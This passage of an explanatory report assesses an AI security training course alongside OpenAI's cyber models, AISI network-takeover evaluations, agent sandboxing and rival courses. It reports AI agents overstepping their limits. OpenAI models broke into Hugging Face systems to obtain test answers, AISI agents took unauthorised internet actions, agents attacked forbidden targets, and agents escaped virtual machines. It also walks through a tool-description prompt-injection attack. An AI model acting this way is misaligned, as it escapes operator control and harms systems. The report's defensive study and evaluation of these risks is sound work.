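| GPT-5.6 Sol with ordinary safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol through Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | 95.0% |

These figures largely measure how readily a model complies, because OpenAI defines the rate as how often a model responds to the requests. They don't mean that GPT-5.6-Cyber is 60 times as skilled as Sol. Daybreak Blue removes the separate filters that OpenAI places around Sol, but Sol completed almost no more requests without them, so nearly all the refusals must have come from the model's own training.

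OpenAI's tests of skill had mixed results:

- GPT-5.6-Cyber did better on ExploitGym, which tests whether an agent can turn a known vulnerability into a working exploit.
- It also did better at finding new vulnerabilities in open-source software and judging how serious they were.
- Sol did better when the task was to search for vulnerabilities and write a detailed report. OpenAI thinks this was because GPT-5.6-Cyber sometimes wrote shorter reports.
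- Sol did best on ExploitBench, a harder exploit test with more protections switched on and less information about the flaw. Each agent had 300 turns, and the gap narrowed when OpenAI allowed 600.

A team may be better off using the general model to write up findings. GPT-5.6-Cyber agrees to nearly every request, but it scored 32.1% on ExploitGym, failing most of a difficult test.

OpenAI also used GPT-5.6-Cyber to examine V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript code. To run websites quickly, V8 compiles their code and leaves out safety checks that seem unnecessary. The model helped find a case where V8 wrongly skipped a check when converting a value to a whole number. The result could be far too large, and if a program used it as a position in a list, an attacker might be able to read or change memory outside that list. The attacker could then use a second flaw to get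 past one of V8's protective barriers.

OpenAI's researchers confirmed the findings and reported them to Google, which fixed the first flaw and listed it as CVE-2026-15903. The fix is good evidence that the flaw was real, but it doesn't show how many false leads came first or how much of the work the researchers did themselves.

SpecterOps, an OpenAI partner, was one of the customers that tried the model early. Atkinson said the model finished work in under a day that earlier models hadn't solved after weeks of occasional effort. He didn't name the task, and his comment appeared in OpenAI's own launch announcement. His firm depends on OpenAI for access, but it also has real experience with this kind of research. His comment is therefore a reason to test the model on similar work, but it doesn't prove a general improvement.

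### What has changed with GPT-6 Cyber

GPT-5.6-Cyber was OpenAI's best security model for about three months. On 5 November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to selected Daybreak Red customers and opened the older model to everyone in that tier, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Cyber "Critical", the top level on its scale of dangerous capabilities, and GPT-5.6-Cyber "High", one level lower.

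The new model, GPT-6 Cyber, is clearly more skilled. It scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, and OpenAI's researchers used it to find 81 previously unknown vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026). Earlier AI models had searched the same code and missed them. Firefox's maker, Mozilla, rated all 81 as high severity, and its rating is stronger evidence than OpenAI's own would be. GPT-6 Cyber also showed that 30 known Firefox problems were more serious than people had thought, which could change the order in which Mozilla fixes them.

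The model developed working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. CNA reports that 588 of the vulnerabilities were previously unknown. ETV Bharat notes that GPT-5.6 Sol had managed 166 with the same testing system. OpenAI sent the kernel's maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed patches, which they now have to review.

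Refusals still distort some comparisons of models' skill. On RemoteExploitBench, a test of attacks over a network, GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks, while GPT-6 Astra through Daybreak Blue completed none because it refused them all. But Astra doesn't lack skill. When the security company Irregular worked with OpenAI to test it on 226 hard challenges in real systems, Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

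Newsbricks' *OpenAI Introduces GPT-6 Cyber for Security Testing* reports that GPT-6 Cyber responds to 96% of requests to build exploits and 97% of requests for authorised red teaming. The rate for GPT-5.6-Cyber, OpenAI's previous security model, is 95%, so GPT-6 Cyber's higher ExploitGym score probably reflects greater skill rather than fewer refusals.

Dragos, which protects industrial systems, tried the new model in a mock power plant and gave it very little information. Dragos's chief AI officer, Rob T. Lee, said the model separated the industrial equipment from the ordinary office computers and found two previously unknown flaws in engineering software. Like Atkinson's comment, this is a partner's account of one success, but it describes the task more clearly.

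### Attacking a simulated company network

To attack a company, an intruder usually has to find more than one flaw and move through many computers and accounts, and a mistake at one point can block everything after it. AISI studied such attacks in *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*. In a comment on *Cyber Ranges for AI*, SpecterOps' sales page for test networks, AISI thanks the firm for designing and building the ones used in the study.

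In The Last Ones, the 32-step corporate network, the agent starts with access to one part and must explore, collect credentials and move between computers until it controls the whole network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Because the builders know a route to the end, AISI can count how many steps an agent completes even if it never finishes. A second network, Cooling Tower, simulates an industrial site.

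AISI has since tested newer models on both networks, allowing each model up to 100 million tokens per attempt. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* gives AISI's first results for Mythos Preview, and its later post on the speed of progress adds results for a newer version of that model and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

| Model | The Last Ones, full takeovers | The Last Ones, average steps | Cooling Tower, full takeovers |
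|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | None | 16 of 32 | Not solved |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | 22 of 32 | Not solved |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | Not given | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | Not given | Not solved |

The newer version of Mythos Preview, which had the same name as the first, did twice as well on The Last Ones. A company that tests a model once can't assume the result will hold after an update. The models also got further when they could use more tokens, and AISI expects them to keep improving beyond 100 million. These results are from the first half of 2026, so the best current models can probably do better.

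The results for Mythos Preview have made one claim on SpecterOps' sales page out of date. SpecterOps still says there that current models struggle with long attacks on large networks, which was fair when no model could finish The Last Ones.

The study's main limit is that no staff or security software defends the networks, and agents face no penalty for setting off alarms. At a well-defended company, an agent that set off alarms might lose its access within minutes. The agents also start inside the network, so the results don't measure how well they could break in. The results do show that a model can take over a small, poorly protected network on its own. AISI plans to add active defences to future tests.

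This gives defenders a reason to close attack paths before an intruder arrives. Winchester made a similar point at Black Hat. He expects AI to make it easy to get into a network, but the later steps can remain difficult if the company has removed most of the routes onward.

### Keeping a testing agent within its task

An agent that can attack a network for its owner can also harm that network or someone else's. OpenAI acknowledged that in 2026 its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to get the answers to a hacking test they were taking. In July, agents in AISI's tests took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. AISI now plans to justify internet access for each test instead of allowing it by default.

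OpenAI measures this problem with a version of ExploitGym that includes a tempting but forbidden target. Without special safety instructions, GPT-5.6-Cyber attacked the target in 5.51% of tests and GPT-6 Cyber in 0.07%. With the instructions, GPT-6 Cyber never attacked it. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* presents staying within the scope that researchers set as one of the model's main improvements. However, the test covers only one kind of overreach, and many others are possible on a real network.

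An agent with more access than it needs can do more damage when something goes wrong. A tester might give an agent an administrator's password to save time when a limited account would be enough. BloodHound maps the best routes to a company's most valuable systems, so access to it also needs care. If an agent with that map reads a malicious web page during a test, a prompt injection on the page could make the agent send the map to an attacker. The agent needs only the part of the map that covers its task, and the team can remove its access when the test ends.

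The Codex agent can act without any check in full-access mode. In auto-review mode, it can work freely inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, and a second model reviews only the actions that would reach outside. The second model can block actions that carry a serious risk of destruction.

Suppose a tester asks Codex to check the refund code on a copy of the support system. Codex can read the files and run tests in either mode, but only auto-review mode keeps it inside the sandbox. If the copy lacks some data, Codex might try to connect to the live customer database. In full-access mode, it could connect if it had a working password. In auto-review mode, the second model would examine the attempt first, and the company could write a policy telling that model the live database is off limits.

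OpenAI strongly encourages Daybreak customers to use auto-review and has changed the app's default settings to steer them towards it. But the reviewer is also a model and can make mistakes. Companies can also set permission profiles in Codex, which limit the systems and actions available to the agent. If a company knows that the agent must never touch the live database, a fixed limit is safer than a rule that a model has to interpret.

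In controlled tests, agents using GPT-6 Cyber and other OpenAI models combined several vulnerabilities to escape from isolated virtual machines and run code on the host computers, Help Net Security reports. OpenAI used the findings to patch its software and tighten its network restrictions. The company advises customers to keep security agents away from sensitive production systems and the open internet, and to regularly test the boundaries of the agents' sandboxes.

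## How does the course compare with others, and does such training work?

LLM Tradecraft is one of the shortest of several courses that teach security teams about AI systems. Others take up to 100 hours and end with a day-long practical exam. There seems to be no published test of whether any of these courses makes people better at their jobs, so a buyer has to rely on the syllabus and on research about other kinds of training.

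### Six courses compared

SANS offers two of the alternatives. *SEC411* is for security staff who are new to AI and concentrates on defence, while *SEC536* teaches people to attack AI systems. OffSec's *AI-300* also teaches attacks and is the longest of the six. Antisyphon Training's *Attacking and Defending AI* lasts eight hours, like LLM Tradecraft. Students in Learn Prompting's *AI Red Teaming and AI Security Masterclass + AIRTP+ Certification* practise on HackAPrompt, a site where people try to make models break their instructions.

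| Course | Length | Labs | Exam | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Tradecraft | 8 hours | Yes, number not stated | None mentioned | – |
| SANS SEC411 | 24+ hours | 5, with more than 125 tasks | None listed | $2,999 |
| SANS SEC536 | 18 hours, or 3 days with an instructor | 15 | Separate GIAC AI Penetration Tester certification | – |
| OffSec AI-300 | 50–100 hours | Simulated company systems | 24-hour practical exam | From $1,749 |
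| Antisyphon | 8 hours | Hacking challenges | None; certificate of completion | $295 |
| HackAPrompt masterclass | About 25 hours | 3 projects | 24-hour open-note exam | $1,199, on sale for $839.30 |

A dash means there is no confirmed public price. The courses also differ in who they suit and how much they depend on an AI company.

| Course | Prior knowledge | Emphasis | Tie to an AI vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
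| LLM Tradecraft | Not stated | Building, attacking and defending AI systems, and using AI for security work | Built with OpenAI; includes Codex |
| SANS SEC411 | Security experience helps; no AI background needed | Defence | None stated |
| SANS SEC536 | Web and application security | Attack | None stated |
| OffSec AI-300 | Security experience and basic familiarity with LLMs | Attack | None stated |
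| Antisyphon | None | Attack and defence | None stated |
| HackAPrompt masterclass | Some use of tools such as ChatGPT helps | Attack, and judging defences | None stated |

The hours are only roughly comparable. The masterclass's 25 hours include about 11 hours of video, and the rest is for reading and projects. Lagonsin says LLM Tradecraft has eight hours of "content" and mentions labs separately, so students who do every lab may need more than eight hours.

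SEC411 costs about $125 per hour of study, Antisyphon's course about $37, and AI-300 $17 to $35, depending on how long the student takes. But an employer also pays for the student's time, and for many companies 100 hours, or two and a half working weeks, will cost more than the course.

### What fits into eight hours

Antisyphon's syllabus shows roughly what a one-day course can cover. It starts with machine learning and how LLMs work, then covers writing prompts, designing a secure application and the common attacks. In the final challenges, students get around safeguards, exploit a document store and misuse an agent's tools. LLM Tradecraft has the same number of hours but adds AI-assisted reverse engineering and security testing, so it must either spend less time on each topic or expect students to know more when they start.

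The longer courses have time for attacks that a beginner might never think of. SEC411 has a whole lab on the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to outside tools. One attack in that lab could work like this if the support agent used another company's parcel-tracking tool:

1. The tool comes with a description of what it does. The program puts this description in the model's context window.
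2. An employee reads the description, finds nothing wrong and approves the tool.
3. The tool's owner later adds an instruction to the description, telling the model to include the customer's full record in every tracking request.
4. The model reads the new description and may obey it, although nobody at the company has approved the change.

SEC411 students learn to block this by "pinning" the description, so the program accepts only the approved version. They also practise keeping tools apart, because a malicious description for one tool can change how the model uses another.

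SEC536 goes further into the software around the model. For example, an attacker might get the support agent to repeat web code in its reply. If the company's chat viewer doesn't treat the reply as plain text, the code could run in the browser of any employee who opens the conversation. SEC536 students also try to work out a hidden system prompt from small differences in response times. An eight-hour course could describe these attacks but would leave students little time to practise them. Even in SEC536, students would have only 72 minutes per lab if they spent all 18 hours on labs.

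A self-paced course also lacks a live opponent. In its *Red Team Operations* course, SpecterOps has students attack a simulated company while real incident responders try to stop them. Students learn how well their methods work when someone notices and reacts, which is hard to reproduce in a recorded lesson.

Some longer courses also have the advantage of a practical exam. OffSec's students have 23 hours and 45 minutes to attack realistic AI systems and up to 24 more hours to write a report, according to the training company Digicomp. The masterclass exam has 40 questions and two live challenges. Passing either exam is better evidence of skill than a certificate of completion, although the organisation that sells each course also sets its exam. An employer who sends someone on LLM Tradecraft would have to test them separately.

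Antisyphon's course looks like the safer purchase for a beginner who mainly wants to understand prompt injection, because its price and syllabus are public and it requires no prior knowledge. Someone whose job will be to test AI systems needs something closer to SEC536 or AI-300. LLM Tradecraft is most attractive to security staff who also want to use AI in their own work, especially if their employer already has Codex.

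### How much demand is there?

Employers want AI skills. ISC2, a membership organisation for security professionals, surveyed 16,029 practitioners and decision-makers worldwide for its 2025 workforce study. ITPro's *Cyber budget cuts are slowing down* reports that 41% named AI as a top skill need, ahead of cloud security at 36%.

The study also found that a shortage of skills now worries security teams more than a shortage of people. ISC2 (2025) reported that 95% of respondents had at least one skill need, 59% had critical or significant ones, and 88% said a skills shortage had led to at least one significant security consequence at their organisation. ISC2 used to estimate how many more workers the field needed, but left that estimate out of the study because of this shift (ISC2, *Cybersecurity Professionals Navigate Evolving Workplaces While Seizing New Opportunities*, 2025).

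In a later survey specifically about training, ISC2's *2026 Security Training Trends* (2026), 47% of security leaders called AI the most pressing skill their organisation was addressing, or planned to address, through training. The two percentages don't show that demand rose from 41% to 47%, because the surveys asked different people different questions.

"AI skills" is also vague, and could mean using a chatbot to summarise alerts, testing an agent for prompt injection or writing a company's AI policy. The surveys are good evidence that employers want staff who understand AI, but weaker evidence that they want staff who can attack it. ISC2 sells training and certifications, so it benefits when employers worry about skills.

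Employers value experience as well as courses. ISACA's *Cybersecurity staffing challenges persist with adaptability and soft skills in high demand* reports on a 2025 survey of more than 3,800 security professionals, in which 60% counted hands-on experience among the top qualifications, just behind adaptability at 61%. Labs offer a little of that experience in a safe setting, but eight hours of them can't replace work on real systems.

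### AI-assisted attacks are a different problem

Companies also cite attacks by people who use AI as a reason for buying training. In a 2026 survey, 78% of organisations reported confirmed or suspected AI-enabled attacks in the past year, according to SANS's *Nation-State Cyber Threats, Critical Infrastructure Attacks and AI Risks*. That figure includes suspected attacks, and a company often can't tell whether a criminal used AI to write a phishing email.

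Attackers can also use AI against systems that don't contain any. Frank points out that AI speeds up attacks on excessive permissions, configuration mistakes and old systems. A company with no agents could still face these faster attacks, and lessons on jailbreaks would do little to prevent them.

LLM Tradecraft's lessons on AI-assisted testing may help defenders find such weaknesses sooner, but they aren't the course's main focus. A company worried mainly about stolen passwords and excessive permissions would probably get more from SpecterOps' free *BloodHound Basics* course. Training on prompt injection becomes more urgent when a company gives an agent access to private data and lets it read messages from strangers.

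### Does security training change what people do?

The best-known recent evidence is discouraging, but it concerns phishing training, which is very different from this course. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, describes an eight-month randomised experiment with more than 19,500 employees at UC San Diego Health. The researchers ran ten simulated phishing campaigns. Some employees who clicked on a phishing link then saw training material, while a control group saw none.

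The trained employees fell for later simulations only 1.7 percentage points less often than the untrained ones. The researchers also found no significant link between how recently employees had completed their yearly security course and how likely they were to fail. The content of the email mattered far more than training. Under 2% of recipients clicked on a link to update an Outlook password, while about 31% clicked on one about a change to the holiday policy.

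The training interrupted employees while they were working, and in about three quarters of cases they spent a minute or less on the page.

There are good reasons to expect better results from a course for security specialists, though they don't prove that it works. Many specialists choose their courses, spend hours on them and use the skills at work. Spotting a phishing email depends on staying alert during a busy day, and a person who knows the warning signs can still miss them. Assessing an agent is a planned job with time to think, so knowing where to look should help more.

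There is little direct evidence on specialist training. In *What Are Cybersecurity Education Papers About?* (2020), Švábenský, Vykopal and Čeleda searched 1,748 papers from two computing education conferences and found 71 on security education. Most of the studies evaluated the teaching with questionnaires asking students for their opinions. These can show whether students enjoyed a lab, but students are poor judges of how many flaws they would miss in a real system.

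Research on other subjects gives stronger support for hands-on teaching. *Active learning increases student performance in science, engineering, and mathematics* (Freeman, Eddy and colleagues, 2014) combined 225 studies of university courses in those subjects. The studies compared ordinary lectures with classes in which students solved problems or discussed the material. Active classes raised exam and test scores by 0.47 standard deviations, enough to move an average student ahead of about 68% of a lecture class. The failure rate was 22% in active classes and 34% in lectures.

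This supports the decision to build LLM Tradecraft around labs instead of videos alone. However, those students were undergraduates, usually on courses much longer than a day, and the exams tested what their teachers had just taught. A security tester has to use a lesson months later on a system the course didn't cover.

Independent student reviews would help a little, but none seem to have appeared for LLM Tradecraft by early December 2026, when the course was only about two months old. Learn Prompting publishes student comments, but a provider naturally chooses favourable ones, and most of these come from earlier live classes. In one comment, an IT director praised the course but said he needed much more time to practise, even though it was several times as long as LLM Tradecraft.

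### Does teaching attacks help defenders more than attackers?

SpecterOps' main argument for teaching attacks is that defenders learned from PowerView, the PowerShell tool its future staff had published. But attackers can learn from the same material, and it saves them as much time as it saves defenders. Criminals can also use a new technique at once, whereas a large company may need months to change its systems. Frank describes how publication helped defenders but doesn't estimate how many intruders used PowerView, so his example can't show which side gained more.

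One reply is that attackers often don't need lessons. IT Brew reported that when Cisco Talos studied real attackers' prompts, most simply claimed to have permission. Keeping advanced jailbreaks out of a course would not have stopped those attackers, but defenders may not realise that such a simple claim works until they try it.

Much of the material is also public already. Researchers have published the methods they used to break leading defences, and SANS lists dozens of attack techniques on the page that advertises SEC536. A course still makes these techniques easier to learn by putting them in order and providing a place to practise, so it gives criminals some extra help, though probably not much.

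A stronger objection is that nobody has a general fix for prompt injection, whereas Microsoft could build better defences against PowerShell attacks into Windows. If students learn an attack that neither they nor the model's provider can prevent, they may gain less from it than attackers do.

That objection applies most to lessons that teach only clever prompts. A company can't retrain OpenAI's model, but it can stop its support agent from reading every customer's record. Seeing an attack succeed can persuade the company's managers to make that change, and repeating the attack afterwards can confirm that it worked. SEC536 pairs each attack with the design choices, controls and warning signs that could have stopped it, which is a good rule for any course of this kind.

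Teaching attacks therefore seems justified when the lesson covers a general method and ends with something the defender can change. Handing out a working attack on a flaw that the product's maker hasn't fixed is much harder to justify. The researchers who found EchoLeak and ZombieAgent reported them to Microsoft and OpenAI long before publishing, and a course can do the same.

### How much depends on OpenAI?

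LLM Tradecraft's lessons on prompt injection should apply to any company's models, since they all read instructions and outside text together. The lessons on using AI for security work may transfer less well. A student who learns to reverse engineer malware in Codex gets used to its commands, its approval settings and the kinds of requests that OpenAI's models refuse. If their employer uses Claude, some of that knowledge won't apply.

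In June, SpecterOps named Anthropic's Mythos alongside Codex and OpenAI's cyber models as tools that defenders need to understand. It advised finding where each technology fits best, measuring the results and then deciding. The course would follow that advice better if students ran at least one exercise on two companies' models and compared the results.

Other courses show ways to reduce the dependence. Antisyphon Training's students can run the labs on their own computers with Open WebUI, a free interface for language models, though they need a fairly powerful graphics card. Another version of the course asks for access to services from OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon, which takes more setting up but lets students see how the suppliers differ. SEC411 students compare how several models split text into tokens, because a filter that catches a word for one model may miss it for another.

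Dependence on one supplier also has advantages. OpenAI's help may give students better tools than they could afford themselves, and everyone in the class works with the same product. Training on Codex suits a company that has already chosen it. The risk is greater for a company still choosing, because its staff may finish the course knowing only one of the options.

### Which skills will last?

Specific attacks go out of date quickly, partly because OpenAI looks for them. According to MIT Technology Review, its GPT-Red model attacks other models while they learn to defend themselves, and both sides improve over many rounds. When GPT-Red finds a new attack, it tries variations to see which work best in each situation. A prompt that works in a lab in December may fail on the next model because OpenAI has trained against something similar.

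Courses have to change just as quickly. According to SANS, SEC411 has grown from about 11 hours of video and two labs to more than 24 hours and five labs. SANS adds new material during each student's four months of access. The masterclass includes lifetime access and future updates, although it still uses challenges from the first HackAPrompt competition in 2023.

LLM Tradecraft students have access for only 30 days, so they may never see the new material that Chiles promises for the Academy. They would benefit from keeping their own notes and, if SpecterOps allows it, copies of the lab exercises.

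When the support agent gets a new model, the exact sentence that fooled the old one may be useless, but some skills should still apply. A student who has learned threat modeling will still ask who can write to the mailbox, which records the agent can read and where its replies can go. Limiting the agent's permissions will still reduce the damage from a successful attack.

Nick Biasini's advice to IT Brew is also durable. He recommends that companies keep a list of their agents, know what each one can access, and record prompts, responses and actions so they can reconstruct an attack. He also suggests setting traps. For example, a company can detect both human and AI intruders by monitoring an unused part of its network and investigating anything that scans it.

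Knowing how to test a defence also stays useful for longer than knowing one way past it. Students who revise each prompt after seeing why it failed learn a method that will also apply to the next defence, while those who try ten prompts from a list learn only whether those ten work. If time is short, the course should favour revising prompts, even though students may finish with fewer successful attacks.

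### How to find out whether the course works

A modest experiment could provide much better evidence than student reviews. A university or another independent group could recruit 60 security practitioners and randomly choose 30 to take the course straight away. The other 30 would take it after the study, which makes it easier to recruit people for the comparison group. The experiment could run as follows:

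1. The researchers build a support agent that no participant has seen. They plant 12 flaws in it, such as an account that can read every customer's record, a returns policy that former staff can still edit, and an image link that can carry data out. They also include some features that look dangerous but are safe.
2. Every participant has three hours to assess the agent and write a report. Both groups may use the same AI tools, because otherwise the test could measure Codex instead of the course.
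3. Half the participants take the course. Nobody learns which flaws the researchers planted.
4. Both groups assess the same agent again.
5. Three months later, both groups assess a different agent with similar flaws, built on another company's model. This tests whether the skills last and whether they transfer.

Graders who don't know which group a report came from would count the real flaws, the false alarms and the fixes that would work. If they didn't count false alarms, a participant could score well by reporting everything as dangerous.

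People may do better the second time simply because they have seen the agent before. The comparison group lets the researchers allow for this:

Effect = (improvement in the course group) − (improvement in the comparison group)

Suppose the course group finds an average of 4 flaws before the course and 7 after it, while the comparison group goes from 4 to 5. The course group improved by 3 and the comparison group by 1, so the estimated effect of the course is 2 more flaws found.

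Sixty people would be enough to detect an effect of that size. If individual improvements have a standard deviation of 2 flaws, the margin of error is about 1 flaw. An estimate of 2 would then be clearly above zero, but the study could easily miss an effect of half a flaw.

The three assessments would take participants a total of 540 hours, and the researchers would need to build two agents and grade 180 reports. Companies the size of OpenAI could afford this, but an outside group should run the study and commit in advance to publishing the results. SpecterOps could supply the course without seeing the test agents, so it couldn't adjust the lessons to match them.

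A third group would test the case for teaching attacks. Its members would spend eight hours on permissions, logging and safe design without carrying out any attacks. If they found as many flaws as the group taught to attack, and proposed equally good fixes, that case would be weaker.

The experiment would measure skill rather than breaches, because serious breaches are too rare for a study of 60 people to show a difference. Three months later, the researchers could also ask employers how many unnecessary agent permissions each participant had removed at work. This count, similar to the one Frank recommends for attack paths, could show whether participants use what they learned.
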